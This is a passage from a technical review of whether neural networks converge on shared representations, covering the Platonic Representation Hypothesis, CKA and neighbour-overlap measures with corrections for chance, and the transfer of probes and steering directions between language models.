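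The five rejected models do not show that universality fails, either. Ognev and colleagues attached Gemma-3-1B to a dictionary trained on Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and the dictionary explained 98.4% as much variance as Gemma's dedicated autoencoder. Their Gemma model was smaller than the rejected one, and they used a later layer and a much more flexible encoder. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

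## Comparing whole representation spaces

Researchers can also compare two models without looking for individual features. They give both models the same inputs and check whether inputs that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's. This requires no dictionary or common tokenizer, and with captioned pictures it works between an image model and a language model. Some of the broadest universality claims therefore rely on it. But similarity scores depend on the models' width and depth, so scores can rise across a suite of increasingly large models even if the models aren't converging.

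### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they have different training objectives, data and types of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene, and better models of either would recover more of the scene.

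Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations are suitable for a model that must perform many tasks, larger models are better at finding the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. The world consists of separate events, and each event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption. A model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under some further conditions, the best such model $f$ satisfies

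$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. These probabilities are the same for images as for captions, because both correspond one-to-one to events. An image model and a language model would therefore learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover such cases.

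Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training datasets, and found that models that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. The highest similarity was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether this meant poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

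#### The models behind the evidence

Two follow-up studies used the same suite of 12 language models and 17 vision models, which form 204 pairs. The language models come from three families: BLOOMZ, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA. A trend in language ability therefore depends on 12 models, and two of the three families share a design.

The 17 vision models are all transformers and form five groups. One group learned from labelled pictures in ImageNet-21K. Another, CLIP, learned to match pictures with captions, and a third consists of CLIP models after fine-tuning. Only the other two groups, MAE and DINOv2, learned from pictures alone. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP resembled language models more than the other vision models did, and that the resemblance fell after fine-tuning on image classification. Similarity between CLIP and a language model is weak evidence of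 independent convergence, since both learned from text.

Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that the models people build are a biased sample. Developers often aim for human-like performance and prefer designs that suit the available hardware. Successful models might resemble one another because of these shared choices, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A better similarity measure can't correct for this, because it can only compare models that have been built.

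### Two ways to score similarity

Suppose that researchers run $n$ inputs through two models and record one activation vector for each input. They put the vectors in the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and subtract the average from each column. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), in its common linear form, is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Another way to describe the same number starts from the inner products between inputs. Each model gives an $n \times n$ table of them, $XX^\top$ or $YY^\top$, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Rotating a model's activations leaves its table unchanged, so two seeds that learned the same representation in different coordinates score 1. Stretching the activations along some directions changes the table and usually lowers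 the score.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* ignores the sizes of distances. If $A_i$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first model, and $B_i$ is the corresponding set in the second, the score is

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i} |A_i \cap B_i|.$$

Huh and colleagues used this score with 1,024 picture–caption pairs and $k = 10$. Their highest result, 0.16, means that the two models shared on average 1.6 of an input's 10 closest neighbours. Models with nothing in common would share about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

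### How width and depth raise the score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is their width, the number of entries in each activation vector.

Take two models of width $d$ whose activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so that every direction varies equally (the data are *isotropic*). A short calculation gives the CKA to expect by chance:

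1. Each of the $d^2$ entries of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of about $n$ independent products, so its expected square is about $n$. The numerator is therefore about $nd^2$.
2. $X^\top X$ has $d$ diagonal entries of about $n$ and roughly $d^2$ other entries with an expected square of about $n$. The sum of squares is about $dn^2 + d^2n$, or $nd(n+d)$.
3. The same holds for $Y^\top Y$. The denominator is the product of the two square roots, so it is also about $nd(n+d)$.

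Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, unrelated models of width 512 would score about 0.34, and unrelated models of width 4,096 would score about 0.80. The score is higher for wider models because independent vectors in a very wide space are nearly perpendicular. Each model's table then has large numbers on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else. This shared pattern makes the two tables look alike even though their small numbers are unrelated.

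For neighbour overlap, the chance score is $k/(n-1)$. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.01 at any width.

Real activations are not isotropic, because much of their variation lies along a few directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for this case. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the amounts of variation along a model's principal directions, its *effective dimension* is

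$$D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

and the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs is $\sqrt{D_A D_B}/(n-1)$. For isotropic data this reproduces the result above. But if two models of width 4,096 both have an effective dimension of 50, their chance score with 1,000 inputs is only 0.05 instead of 0.80. The simple formula can therefore greatly overstate the problem for real models.

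The problem does occur in real networks, however. Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers within two families, using the same 1,024 pictures. The score a pair needed to exceed chance rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88). They also proved that width inflates CKA when two models do share some structure. In a simple random model with a fixed number of inputs, the score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true similarity.

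Depth affects similarity scores because researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 288 scores, and comparing it with a 40-layer model gives 480. The highest of many chance scores tends to increase slowly as the number of scores grows. When Gröger and colleagues replaced the activations with noise, the highest CKA was clearly greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

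Larger models are usually both wider and deeper. CKA can therefore rise with model size even if the models' real similarity stays the same.

### What survives a correction for chance

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs. For a vision model and a language model, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture gets a random one. Use the same shuffle in every layer, recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
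3. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times, and find the threshold $c$ that only about 5% of the highest scores exceed.
4. Replace the real score $s$ with $(s-c)/(1-c)$, or with 0 if $s$ is below the threshold.

A perfect score remains 1, and a score that chance could easily produce becomes 0. The shuffled scores go through the same search over layers as the real score, so the threshold accounts for both depth and width.

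Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison on all 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

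(Unbiased CKA is a version of CKA that corrects analytically for chance similarity.) The trend in CKA largely disappeared, while the trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. So after the correction there was still evidence that the models have similar global geometry, but little evidence that this similarity grows with ability.

A version of CKA that responds only to the distances between very close inputs showed no alignment after correction. The models therefore placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. On this evidence, Gröger and colleagues proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships". It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because spaces with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not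 true.

They found a similar pattern with videos, where neighbour overlap increased with language ability only for the larger video models. The language models came from the same three families, so this test extends the result to videos but not to other language models.

### Whether the correction removes a real trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction itself can remove a trend in CKA. After shuffling, the highest score usually comes from the layers with the highest effective dimension, where chance contributes most. The highest real score may come from other layers, where chance contributes much less, so the correction subtracts a threshold set by different layers.

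Suppose a small model's highest CKA is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.10, while a larger model's highest CKA is 0.45 and its threshold is 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.21, so the larger model now scores lower than the small one. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance score is the same in every layer.

To see how often this happens, Shi and colleagues paired the 17 vision models with four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between model size and score, which is 1 if the score always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

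| Family | Parameters | Trend in highest CKA | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After the correction, the trend disappeared in the three model families that Gröger and colleagues used. It survived in Pythia because raw CKA rose much faster with model size than the threshold did. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the trend would weaken in Pythia, but it didn't. Someone who had tested only Pythia would have concluded that global convergence survives the correction.

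When they chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the language model or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That conclusion seems right, but their explanation is incomplete. For LLaMA-1, they also corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score, which should avoid subtracting another layer's threshold. The trend still reversed, to −0.88, contrary to their prediction.

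This analysis also includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Three models can appear in only six orders, so even a perfect trend within a family would occur by chance one time in six. Depth and width both increase with size in these families, so it is impossible to tell their effects apart.

The two studies disagree about unbiased CKA, and the disagreement is hard to explain. By Shi and colleagues' formula, its chance scores average zero, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Correcting for chance by shuffling should therefore barely change any trend in unbiased CKA, and within each of their four model families it changed the trend by at most 0.06. In Gröger and colleagues' results, however, the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after the correction. They pooled all the families instead of analysing each one separately, but this alone shouldn't make such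 a tiny correction matter.

Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues capped extreme values before scaling each vector to the same length. Shi and colleagues used this preparation on the middle layers of BLOOMZ and, after subtracting the average chance score, found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the cap, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. The claim that larger BLOOMZ models have neighbourhoods more like those of vision models therefore depends on the cap, which is a choice about the analysis rather than the models.

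### Shared structure without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the contrast between local and global similarity. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If only one shows a trend, either difference could be the reason.

You and colleagues therefore added a measure that is global but ignores distances. A *minimum spanning tree* connects all $n$ inputs with $n-1$ links of the smallest possible total length. They built one tree for each model and counted the links the two trees shared. On the same 204 pairs, with the same correction for chance, this overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.968.

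To account for distances again, they gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length. A mild penalty, which reduces the weight by about 9% for a 10% disagreement, lowered the scores to around 85% of their original values. A penalty ten times as strong, which reduces the weight by about 61% for the same disagreement, lowered them to between 35% and 39% of their original values.

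Some decline is inevitable, because any disagreement now lowers the score. The increase with model size also weakened at both scales, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that the models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

The part about distances agrees with Gröger and colleagues. The part about global structure has weaker support, because a spanning tree also captures local structure. Shi and colleagues prove that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. In their test with 136 pairs of models, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The other links, which connect separate clusters, overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs but showed no established trend with model size. The close correlation between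 the two measures is therefore to be expected if both mostly measure local neighbourhoods.

### Coarse and fine agreement

Being one of an input's 10 nearest neighbours is weak evidence of similarity if the collection has only 1,024 inputs. A picture of a red sports car may have a lorry among its neighbours because the collection contains few other vehicles. A vision model and a language model would then both place the lorry near the car without representing cars in the same way.

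*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection. It compared DINOv2 with the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA and kept the number of neighbours at 10. The overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 picture–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a large collection, the vision model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours don't match even though both are reasonable.

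Pairs of models with the same type of input kept much more of their agreement. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with CLIP's vision model, and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA with the 13-billion-parameter version. Overlaps in the large collections stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The two OpenLLaMA models are closely related, but DINOv2 and CLIP come from different developers and were trained in different ways, so a shared origin can't explain the whole difference.

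The agreement between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also point out that 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%. The "local" similarity that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction may therefore be agreement about broad categories.

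Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection measures agreement at a finer scale, so the fall doesn't contradict the earlier result. Koepke and colleagues describe their test in much the same way. The remaining dispute is whether "convergence" requires agreement on fine details. Two models would seem to need such agreement to share a representation of reality, but not to sort the world into similar categories.

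Shi and colleagues' measurements show how much the answer depends on the models in the suite. They enlarged a collection of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384 and measured how quickly the overlap of 10 neighbours fell.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Typical fall when the collection doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M with different seeds | 4 | Under 1% |
| Two vision models | 10 | About 14% |
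| A vision model and a language model | 15 | About 33% |
| Unrelated representations | – | 50% |

Seed replicates match on fine detail almost as well as on coarse categories, so comparing seed replicates alone would not have shown that other models match mostly on coarse categories.

#### Newer models and longer captions

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continues in newer models. They compared 55 language models with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 pairs, and used the earlier models' trend to predict the similarity scores of models that outperform Llama 3 70B on at least one benchmark. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average score. Similarity to DINOv2 had levelled off, and excluding models with instruction tuning or other post-training didn't change this.

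The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and Wikitext, two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. The vision models may also have set the limit, since Koepke and colleagues varied only the language models and the size of DINOv2, using four sizes. Ruling this out would require improving the language and vision models together. Still, the result shows the risk of extrapolating from a suite of models, because the trend was real among those that Huh and colleagues tested but was a poor guide to later ones.

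Short captions could be another reason for the low scores. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raised the similarity. Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures and found that the gains stopped after 100 to 250 words. They took the agreement between two vision models as a realistic maximum. Vision–language pairs reached 83 to 92% of this maximum on CKA, but only 51 to 58% on representational similarity analysis, which compares the ranking of all the distances.

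CKA gives most weight to the few directions with the greatest variation, so these figures fit the idea that only the coarse layout is shared. But the gap between vision and language also depends on which vision models set the maximum. One of the comparisons between vision models pairs DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3. Vision models from unrelated developers might agree less with each other, which would make the gap look smaller.

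### Language models before and after the decision

All of these studies compare language models with vision models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compares language models with each other on reasoning tasks. Its 16 models are all instruction-tuned transformers, from 8 families and with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main averages cover the 91 pairs formed by 14 of them, and the two largest models serve as a separate check. Only 10 of the 91 pairs are within one family, so the averages mostly reflect comparisons between families.

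The models answered 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each model, Usama and Chang looked for the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. They treated this layer as the point of decision. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in the layers before it and 0.274 in the layers after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. They conclude that language models encode a question in similar ways but produce their answers differently. If so, interpretability findings about early layers should carry over to other models more often than findings about late layers.

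The direction of this result is plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Usama and Chang didn't subtract a chance score from either number. With 800 questions and a width of 3,000, isotropic activations would score 0.79 by chance. Since 0.274 is far below that, the activations after the decision must vary along fewer directions, which lowers their chance score. If effective dimension falls at the decision layer, part of the gap reflects a change in the chance score. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision.

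The models' representations were also more similar on hard questions than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most 4 of the 14 models answered correctly, and 0.830 on questions that at least 10 answered correctly. Neighbour overlap, which has a negligible chance score here, was also higher on the hard questions (0.645, compared with 0.584). The Platonic hypothesis would suggest the opposite, because models that answer correctly should have a more accurate picture of reality. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones, but they haven't tested this explanation.

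A shared representation also doesn't have to affect behaviour. A classifier trained to detect correct answers in one model was right 66% of the time in another, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the relevant directions from a model's activations, between 1.5 and 5.5% of its answers changed, depending on the procedure. Similarity scores can't show whether a model uses what it shares with others, so some researchers instead transfer a direction to a second model and test whether it changes the output.

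### Shuffled inputs and untrained networks

Usama and Chang also measured the similarity of untrained models with random weights. These had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models.

Width could explain much of the 0.864, but it can't explain the neighbour overlap. Trained models had an overlap of 0.435, which is far above the roughly 0.01 expected if the inputs had been shuffled, but below the 0.592 for untrained models.

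Shuffling the inputs leaves both trained models unchanged and breaks only the link between them, so it shows what the score would be if their arrangements of the inputs were unrelated. But models can arrange inputs alike for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. Two questions that share many words or have similar lengths may produce similar activations in almost any network. An untrained network preserves some of this similarity, which shuffling destroys.

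| Comparison | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Both trained models | Do the models arrange the inputs alike at all? |
| Untrained networks | Inputs and architectures | Did training make the models more alike? |
| Seed replicates | The training recipe | How high could the score realistically be? |

Gröger and colleagues' correction uses shuffled inputs, so it can show that two models are similar, but not that training made them similar. Lan and colleagues' control in the feature-matching experiments doesn't show this either, because they compared a trained Pythia with an untrained copy rather than comparing two untrained networks.

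Usama and Chang attribute the similarity of untrained models largely to the transformer architecture and conclude that training makes models less similar. They tested only transformers, so their results can't confirm the role of the architecture. If untrained Mamba models were as similar to untrained transformers as those transformers are to each other, the similarity would have to come from the inputs or from properties that both architectures share.

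The result doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis either. Huh and colleagues predict that trained models become more alike as they become more capable, and this could happen even if similarity first drops below its level before training. To test this, researchers would need to follow models from different families through training, with the first checkpoint saved before the first step.

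## Carrying directions and probes from one model to another

Researchers take a direction or probe that works in one model, such as a direction that separates true answers from false ones, translate it into another model's activations, and check whether it still works. To translate it, they fit a map between the two models on some text. Whether it still works has depended on this text at least as much as on which models they tested.

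### From one residual stream to another

A direction found in one model means nothing in another as it stands, because the two have no common coordinate system. Researchers therefore proceed as follows:

1. They run the same unlabeled prompts through both models and record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. Only the ends of the prompts have to correspond, so the models can have different tokenizers.
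2. They fit a linear map that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's, $h_T \approx M h_S + b$. The usual method is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\|M\|_F^2$ that keeps the map's entries small.
3. They send the direction through the map and use it in the target, without any labels from the target.

A steering direction $\delta$ is the difference between two activations, $h$ and $h+\delta$. If these map to $Mh+b$ and $M(h+\delta)+b$ in the other model, the offset $b$ cancels when we subtract them, so the direction should map to $M\delta$. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), an early attempt to steer large models with vectors from small ones, adds $b$ to each vector it transfers, which gives them all a shared component unrelated to their concepts.

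A probe is a different kind of object, because it turns a state into a score $w^\top h_S$. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carry it by a different route. They translate the target's state back into the source's space with a second map, $h_S \approx M' h_T + b'$, and apply the probe there. The score is then

$$w^\top(M'h_T + b') = (M'^\top w)^\top h_T + \text{constant},$$

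so the carried probe is $M'^\top w$. The choice of route can decide the result. A truthfulness probe from Llama-3.1-8B kept 89% of its target's above-chance performance in Gemma 3 12B when they used the reverse map, and 10% when they used the forward map. Someone who had tried only the forward map might have concluded that the two models represent truthfulness differently.

### Recovery and its controls

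The natural standard for a carried tool is the tool that researchers would have built in the target from the target's own labels. *Recovery* is the share of this native tool's effect that the carried one reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

Here $E$ is the outcome, such as accuracy, and $E_0$ is its value without any tool. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answers 58% of a set of science questions correctly unaided and 93% with its own direction. If a direction from another model raised its accuracy to 75.5%, the recovery would be 50%.

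A high recovery means little if any vector of the same length would do as well, so researchers compare the carried direction with three controls. The first is a random direction in the target. The second is a random direction perpendicular to the native one, which rules out accidental resemblance, though in a space with thousands of dimensions these two controls are almost the same. The third, the *mapped-random* control, is more informative. Researchers send a random direction from the source through the same map, which reveals any effect that comes from the map itself. A map tends to send everything towards the directions in which the target's activations vary most, and pushing along those could change the output whatever the original direction meant.

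### Eleven models and 110 pairs

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They are three sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, plus Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Each model served as a source for the other ten, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

Two of the tools read information from activations. To build the *correctness direction*, the researchers took 50 labeled questions. For each one, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, and then they averaged the differences. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they used the direction to score every option and chose the highest. They tested it on the harder ARC set of science questions and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions.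 The *sentiment probe* is the difference between the average activations for 50 positive and 50 negative reviews. The researchers also carried a direction connected with refusal from one model to another, and its transfer depended on the text used for the map in much the same way.

Armstrong and colleagues built the general map from 5,400 ordinary questions in nine domains. For a second map, they added unlabeled text of the kind that the tool reads, either the answer options of 200 questions from each dataset, with the correct ones unmarked, or 256 reviews.

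| Text used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar tasks from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions plus task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Control: mapped-random direction | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

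The best carried probes matched the target's own sentiment probe, which averaged 89.5%. The task prompts accounted for nearly all of this result, since adding 5,400 ordinary questions to them made little difference. Even a few task prompts helped, as ten ARC questions with their options raised recovery from 16% to about 43%, and 50 raised it to 77%.

A recovery of 16% on ARC corresponds to roughly 60% accuracy, because zero recovery means matching the target's unaided accuracy, which is already far better than guessing. Over the nine targets tested, accuracy averaged 57% without a tool and 79% with the native direction. A random direction has a recovery of around −150% because its accuracy is close to chance. The direction carried through the general map therefore separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved little on the target's unaided accuracy.

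The high figure on TruthfulQA is also weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. Armstrong and colleagues also built directions in the target without any labels, by taking the main axis along which the answer options vary. With 200 questions, this recovered 86% of the native gain on TruthfulQA, compared with 98% for the carried direction. On ARC the same procedure gave −14%, compared with 88%. The ARC result is better evidence that something specific passed from source to target, because this procedure didn't find a useful direction in the target's unlabeled activations.

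### Why the text matters

The general map did worst on ARC, even though the general text included 600 ARC questions. That text contained only questions, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the results to *coverage*, the extent to which the map's text varies along the direction that the tool uses.

Let $\delta$ be the source's tool, a difference between two average activations. Split it into components $a_i$ along the principal directions of the source's activations on the map's text, and let $s_i$ be the amount of variation along each. Ridge regression passes on only a fraction $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ of each component. If the text varies a lot along a direction, nearly all of the component gets through. If it never varies along that direction, the regression has no data on where to send the component and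 sends it to zero. The *coverage score* measures how much of the tool survives:

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}.$$

Suppose a tool has two equal components. The text varies strongly along the first component and not at all along the second, so 90% of the first carries over and none of the second does. Then $c = \sqrt{0.81/2}$, or about 0.64. The carried tool points only along the first component, however similar the two models are.

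Armstrong and colleagues prove what follows if the models do correspond linearly. The argument is short:

1. Assume that on both the map's text and the tool's own prompts, the target's activations equal $A h_S + b$ plus noise, for some fixed matrix $A$.
2. The target's native tool is then $A\delta$ on average, because the offset cancels in the difference between two averages.
3. The carried tool is on average $A\delta'$, where $\delta'$ is the part of $\delta$ that the regression passes on.
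4. The error is therefore $A(\delta-\delta')$, which comes entirely from the part that the text leaves uncovered.

They also derive a limit on how far apart the two average tools can point. If that angle is $\theta$, then

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|A\|\,\|\delta\|}{\|A\delta\|} \ge 1.$$

With full coverage, the two tools coincide. The factor $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models and is large if $A$ shrinks the tool much more than other directions. The bound is loose. For example, average coverage for ARC with task prompts was 0.83, which allows an angle of up to 34 degrees between the two tools even in the best case, $\kappa=1$.

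Coverage predicted recovery well overall, but it was much better at identifying which text is good enough than which models correspond. Average coverage for ARC rose from 0.31 with arithmetic problems to 0.58 with ordinary questions and 0.83 with task prompts, and recovery rose with it. Across more than 16,000 runs for all the tools, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. However, all these runs reuse the same 11 models, and much of the difference between runs is in the text. When the map's text was held fixed, coverage mostly failed to predict which pairs of models would transfer well, although ARC with task prompts was an exception.

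The proposition also assumes a linear correspondence, which a universality claim has to establish. The support for this assumption is empirical. Armstrong and colleagues measured how well the maps predict the target's activations with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. A flexible, nonlinear map improved $R^2$ by only about 0.05, and many small linear maps, each fitted to similar prompts, did barely better than one large map. A linear map therefore describes the correspondence fairly well within the text it was fitted to. The agreement between models that these maps can exploit doesn't extend far beyond that text, which also limits the Platonic hypothesis.

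### What the eleven models can support

On ARC, recovery with the general map averaged 45% within families and 11% across them. When the data used to fit the map included task prompts, the averages were 85% and 88%. A study that fitted its maps only on ordinary questions might well have reported that correctness directions are partly specific to a family. On TruthfulQA, family made almost no difference with either map, and the size gap between two models made no difference when the map was fitted with task prompts.

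The source model's size did matter for ARC. Every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters reached a recovery of 86% or more with task prompts, but the two smallest, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target. The correctness direction hardly works even within these two models. Llama's own direction lowered its ARC accuracy from 37% to 34%, and Qwen's raised it from 45% to only 49%. A model without a good direction seems to have little to transfer, which also suggests that the map between models doesn't create an effective direction by itself. Testing a source with random weights would be a cleaner check on that.

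The ARC results exclude the same two models as targets. Recovery is calculated by dividing by the native gain, which makes it meaningless when that gain is close to zero, so Armstrong and colleagues required a native direction to beat the unaided model by at least five points. The exclusion is reasonable, but it limits the finding to targets that have a working ARC direction. For those targets, a direction from another model will usually do nearly as well. The finding doesn't establish how many models have a working direction, and two of the 11 in this suite didn't.

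With only 11 models, the estimates of transfer are imprecise. For ARC with the general map, resampling the pairs gives an interval of 2% to 30% around the average of 16%, which suggests weak but real transfer. Resampling the models gives −23% to 46%, which is compatible with no transfer. Armstrong and colleagues report the intervals from resampling models, because pairs share models, and found them two to three times wider throughout. Even these intervals are probably too narrow for a claim about language models in general, because they treat the 11 models as independent. Nine of the models come from three families, so the effective number is lower.

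Each of the study's "five seeds" is a new draw of prompts and controls for the same models, so the seeds are not replicates of model training. All 11 models are open, instruction-tuned transformers. The researchers also tested the correctness and sentiment tools on four base models. Recovery with task prompts was 93% to 101% on TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% on ARC, where only two of the four qualified as targets. All four are base versions of models already in the suite, so they extend the result to another stage of training but not to a new model lineage.

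The study also did not transfer sparse autoencoder features or circuits, which Armstrong and colleagues say may need a different form of map. *VERS* (2026) gives some reason to expect that richer tools will transfer less well, even within one model family. A steering direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters. But a tool that describes an activation vector in words and then rebuilds the vector from the description transferred only in part. It explained 63% of the variance in its own model but 33% to 39% in larger ones.

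The results support the claim that simple directions can be carried between open transformers from five families, provided the target model has a working version of the direction and the map was trained on the right kind of text. The title *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* makes a much broader claim.

### Disagreements that coverage explains

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), published a few months earlier by some of the same researchers, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It paired five "teacher" models with four "student" models and replaced or blended the student's internal state with a translated state from the teacher. Translation maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average $R^2$ of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on arithmetic. Maps fitted on arithmetic had an average of 0.26 on arithmetic and −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Performance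 dropped across tasks in all 20 pairs, and the paper concluded that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces.

The 11-model study reproduced the failure and then removed it by fitting the maps on text from more domains. A map fitted on one domain had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the other eight, where it was extrapolating. A single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47. Most of the models in the earlier study reappear in the later one, so a change of models can't account for the reversal. Fitting on more domains doesn't ensure that a map works on a new one, though, since a map fitted on eight domains still scored −0.62 on the ninth.

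The effect on behaviour is harder to judge in the earlier study. The interventions corrected an average of 25% of the TruthfulQA questions that the teacher got right and the student got wrong, but this figure uses the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths for each teacher–student pair. The correction rate also had almost no relation to $R^2$ (a correlation of −0.07), so a map's overall accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether the interventions it transfers will work.

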